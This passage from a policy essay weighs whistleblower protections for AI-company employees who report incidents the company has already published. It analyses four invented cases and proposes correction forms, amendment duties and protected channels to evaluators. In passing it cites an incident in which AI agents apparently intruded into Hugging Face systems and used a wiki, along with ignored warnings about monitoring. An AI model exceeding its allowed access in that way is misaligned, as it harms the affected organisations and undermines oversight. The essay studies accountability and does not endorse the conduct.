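A company that has published a report can argue that the authorities already have the facts. OpenAI said something similar in August, after Representative Greg Casar asked it about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Casar's follow-up letter, OpenAI referred him to its Black Hat talk, its blog post, its technical reports and the assessments by METR and Redwood Research. Casar said the reply revealed "significant security errors" but, according to his office, called it insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

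In a later letter, twenty House Democrats identified a more important gap. According to Constantin, they wrote that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention that two employees had warned executives about monitoring. The lawmakers cited The New York Times for those warnings. The omission is a strong objection to a complete bar on later reports, which would have forbidden the employees to tell even Congress. A defender of the newness requirement can reply that the lawmakers needed the omitted fact, and that the requirement would have protected anyone who gave it to them.

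Repeated reports also take up officials' time, though probably not much. In a post quoted by thezvi, Jasmine Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a petition for slower AI development, herself included, made up 8 to 10 percent of the staff of frontier developers. That implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If one in a hundred of them wrote to California's attorney general about the same incident, and each letter took an hour to read, one official would need about a month to read them all. Requiring reports to contain new information would save little of that time, because someone would still have to read each letter to find out whether it did. The requirement could save more time by discouraging people from writing, but it would also discourage employees who had new information and weren't sure it was new.

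The argument about candor is more serious. If employees make further accusations after their company publishes a failure, its executives may decide to publish less next time. They often have that choice. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not have covered the agents' use of the German wiki. Disclosure could become even more voluntary. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to report incidents.

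Companies publish incident reports partly because they fear exposure. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo, but only after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode. If employees could not speak after publication, executives would have less to fear from leaving things out. A counterargument is that fear of exposure has little effect when hardly anyone knows about an incident. A company whose model misbehaved briefly in a training run could probably keep that secret, and may publish only if it expects fair treatment. That is a good reason to reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and fully, as the Justice Department already does for corporate crimes. It is a weaker reason to silence employees, because a company can get the reduced penalty while they remain free to speak.

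Another argument for a limit is that employees may reveal details that help attackers or expose other people's data. Publication can increase the danger, because once attackers know which system failed, one more detail may show them how to break into it. One objection is that the harm depends on the detail and on who receives it. An attorney general can read about an unrepaired flaw in confidence, whereas a newspaper story might reach thousands of potential attackers. Defenders of the limit can answer that government offices leak too, and that engineers may misjudge which details are dangerous. These risks are good reasons to use secure channels and take care with technical details, but not to keep employees silent about managers' decisions.

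### The case against a limit

Campaigners for whistleblowers object that OpenAI chose what to publish. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch accuse it of "strong self-policing—of its own safety staff, but not of its own behavior". The claim that OpenAI does not police its own behavior is overstated, since it has published several failures that no outsider had found. But OpenAI did choose what its August report would cover, and it left out the employees' warnings.

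Employees, like companies, choose which facts to report. An engineer sees only part of an incident and may want to damage a manager she dislikes, while a company can invite outsiders to check its account. Critics reply that OpenAI also set the limits of that check. Nolan reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the METR and Redwood investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is too harsh on the investigation of the agents' behavior, because the investigators tested their sample and believed they had nearly all the relevant transcripts. It is fairer with regard to the company's decisions, which the investigators had no mandate to examine. An official who hears from both the company and an employee can at least check each account against the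 other.

Another argument against a limit is that an employee can't know what a regulator already knows. In early September 2026, an OpenAI employee who knew about the wiki had no way to tell which authorities also knew. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

If the law protected employees only when they reported new information, lawmakers could make that requirement fairer by having courts compare an employee's information only with what the company had published, and by protecting anyone who reasonably believed her information was new. That would remove much of the uncertainty. But if the company dismissed her, its lawyers could still question her about every paragraph of the report and whether she had read it. She would have to show that her information was new, or that she reasonably believed it was,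 before a court considered why she had been dismissed.

Corroboration is itself evidence, as California's supreme court recognized in *Kolla's*. Its weight depends on how the employee knows what she reports. Suppose an investigator thinks it 60 percent likely that executives did not know about a message board, as the company claims. An engineer who attended the relevant meetings then supports the claim, as such a witness would 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The odds that the claim is true rise from 3:2 to 6:1, or about 86 percent. If a second, independent witness of the same quality also supports it, the odds rise to 24:1, or 96 percent. An engineer who has only read the incident report would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so her statement should not change the investigator's estimate.

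In this example the testimony helps the company, so a developer with an accurate report can benefit when its employees are free to discuss it. The calculation fails if the witnesses are not independent. Ten colleagues who all heard the same rumor on Slack supply no more evidence than one. An investigator can check for this by asking each of them how they know, but only if they come forward. A rule that reports must contain new information would discourage some of them, because they would be confirming a claim the company had already published.

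Opponents of a limit also say that it rewards partial reports. This is clearly true of a complete bar, but less obvious for a newness requirement, which leaves employees free to reveal whatever the company omitted. A careful company could still gain from a newness requirement by writing vaguely. If the report said that "staff raised questions about testing", and an engineer later revealed that a vice president had refused to turn on the monitors, the company could claim it had already disclosed the substance. A court that required the company's report to be as specific as the engineer's disclosure, as in *Fitzgibbon*, would reject the claim. But the engineer would have to decide whether to speak before knowing how a court would rule, and some engineers would not take the risk.

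The arguments against a complete bar are therefore much stronger than those for it. Requiring later reports to contain new information, with a generous test of reasonable belief, is easier to defend but brings little benefit, because officials can ignore a letter that contains nothing new.

### Four employees

The table compares how the positions apply to four invented cases. In each, the law covers the employer and the kind of wrongdoing alleged, and the only tests are reasonable belief and the newness requirement.

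| Case | Complete bar | Newness requirement | No effect | Guided reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer repeats the company's report to a legislator | No protection | No protection | Protection | Protection, and the legislator asks what she saw herself |
| An engineer disputes the stated cause in a letter to the attorney general | No protection | Protection if she relies on unpublished facts | Protection | Protection, and the office asks which statement is wrong and how she knows |
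| An engineer gives a journalist details that attackers could use | No protection | Protection, because the details are new | Usually no protection in the United States | The same, but she can take the details to an official in confidence |
| An engineer makes a sincere mistake in a letter to the attorney general | No protection | Protection if her belief is reasonable, because the claim is new | Protection if her belief is reasonable | The same, and the office checks her claim against the published report |

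#### The engineer who repeats the report

An engineer might send a legislator her company's 40-page incident report with one paragraph marked and a letter saying that it worries her. The legislator could read the paragraph without her help, but his staff might not understand why it matters. Her letter would do the company almost no harm beyond what its own report had already done. If the company dismissed her for writing it, a newness requirement would give the company a defense unrelated to the quality of her work or the safety of its systems. Under guided reporting, the legislator would ask whether she had seen any of the events herself and could therefore serve as a witness.

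#### The engineer who disputes the cause

Companies and outsiders often agree on what happened but not on why. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI attributed its recent incidents both to weak security controls and to models that had improved faster than it expected. They also report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

Suppose an engineer tells the attorney general that the speed of progress was not the real cause, because her team had predicted the behavior in a memo. The memo is a new fact, so she would be protected even if the law required new information. If she has no memo but thinks the company gives too much weight to the models' progress, she is offering an expert opinion on public facts. A court applying the old federal cases would probably have denied her protection. That would be a poor result, because the company will base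 its repairs on what it believes went wrong, and the engineer may understand the system better than whoever wrote the report. She should still say whether she disputes a fact or only its importance, so that the attorney general knows what to investigate.

#### The engineer who helps attackers

The most dangerous of the four disclosures is the one to a journalist, in which an engineer describes how agents got through a flaw that other companies have not yet repaired. A newness requirement would protect her because the details are unpublished, even though attackers want them for the same reason. It would not protect the engineer who sent a legislator a public document. The law would need a separate rule on recipients to avoid these results, and the newness requirement would then add nothing useful.

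Wiblin argues that employees should object loudly inside AI companies, and sometimes quit and speak in public. An employee can usually speak publicly about a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. She can tell a journalist that the flaw existed, when managers learned of it and what they decided. European law makes a similar distinction. Under Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive, a person who breaks a duty of secrecy escapes liability only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was necessary to reveal a breach. An employee would seldom have such grounds for disclosing exploit instructions, but she might for disclosing the date on which a manager learned of the flaw.

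#### The engineer who is wrong

Suppose an engineer finds an alert with an unfamiliar case number and tells the attorney general that her company has concealed a second intrusion. In fact, two teams had recorded the same intrusion separately. She did not lie, and the number gave her some reason for suspicion. A rule that protects only new information would protect her false accusation, because it does not appear in the company's report, but would not protect a colleague who accurately repeated what the report says.

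Sayidali and colleagues think the federal proposals are right to use the reasonable-belief standard. OpenAI's policy uses the same standard and withdraws protection only from people who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading. After the October dismissals, its research leaders wrote that they would remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Neither statement shows how OpenAI would treat this engineer.

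The company's report can reasonably affect her case in one way, as evidence about what she believed. If it explained that two teams had recorded the same intrusion, and she had read the explanation and had no reason to doubt it, a court might find her belief unreasonable. The report would not reduce her protection if she had a reason to think the explanation was false.

### Designs that could make later reports more useful

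#### A correction form

An authority or a company could offer a short form for employees who want to correct an incident report. It might ask five things:

- Which passage is wrong, or where does something belong that is missing?
- What actually happened?
- Did you see this yourself, read it or hear it from someone?
- What record would confirm it, and where is that record?
- Could any of these details help an attacker?

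The form is hypothetical, but OpenAI could easily add it to its September framework, which already lets employees flag suspected cases. Answers on the form would save investigators time, especially in deciding whether a report is corroboration or repetition.

The main drawback is that precise answers can identify the person who gave them, so an employee writing to an authority should be able to skip any question. The form must also stay optional, or employers will argue that a report sent in an ordinary email does not count.

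#### A duty to amend

A law could require a developer to amend its incident report within, for example, 15 working days of learning that a material statement was false or that an omission made it misleading. The company would mark and date the change and keep the old version online. OpenAI and Anthropic have both corrected incident posts within days without such a law, so the work is manageable.

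American securities law suggests a useful limit on the duty. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted that a company has a duty to correct a statement about the past that was wrong when the company made it, but not a duty to update a forecast that later events made inaccurate. Incident reports are mostly about the past, so a duty to correct would cover most of what matters. A developer would not have to revise its report every time it learned something new about its models.

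Lawyers would probably respond by making first reports vaguer. They might also resist amendments that a plaintiff could quote in court. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring every report to include certain facts, such as dates and the number of affected systems, and by not penalizing honest errors that the company corrects on time. Someone would still have to decide which errors are material, and employees would often be the only people outside management who could say that the company had learned of one.

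#### Published questions

Authorities could also publish a list of what they still want to know. House Democrats did something close to this in October, when they sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions in a public letter. An employee who reads such a letter no longer has to guess whether Congress already has a fact about the subjects it covers. Such a list takes almost no effort to produce, but it shows the company where an investigation is heading, so a regulator that feared the destruction of evidence might prefer to keep some questions private.

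#### A protected channel to evaluators

Many employees would rather talk to a technical evaluator than to a prosecutor. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If an evaluator interviewed 30 people in private, the company could not easily tell which of them had mentioned an ignored warning.

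Speaking to an outside evaluator is useful only if the evaluator can publish what it learns. Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, currently including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those at the second level can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, at the third level, has similar publishing rights and employee-like access. If an employee spoke to an evaluator at the lowest level, the evaluator would need Anthropic's permission to publish what she said.

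Developers worry about leaks, and NDTV reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests and audits at least once a year, periodic reviews of who has access, and a system that escalates security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. Those measures should help against intruders but offer less protection against a trusted person who decides to leak information.

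The channel would also depend on the companies, because the evaluators do. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Lawmakers could name approved evaluators as lawful recipients of reports, so that employees would not have to rely on a company's promise. But a public body would then have to decide which organizations were competent and independent enough.

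A company could start with a narrower promise that lists what staff may tell a named evaluator about ignored warnings. This would give staff some of the clarity that, according to Hindustan Times, Tomek Korbak has asked for. The House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise more broadly not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. But OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, so that promise might not have prevented the October dispute. A list of permitted facts and recipients would be harder to argue about.
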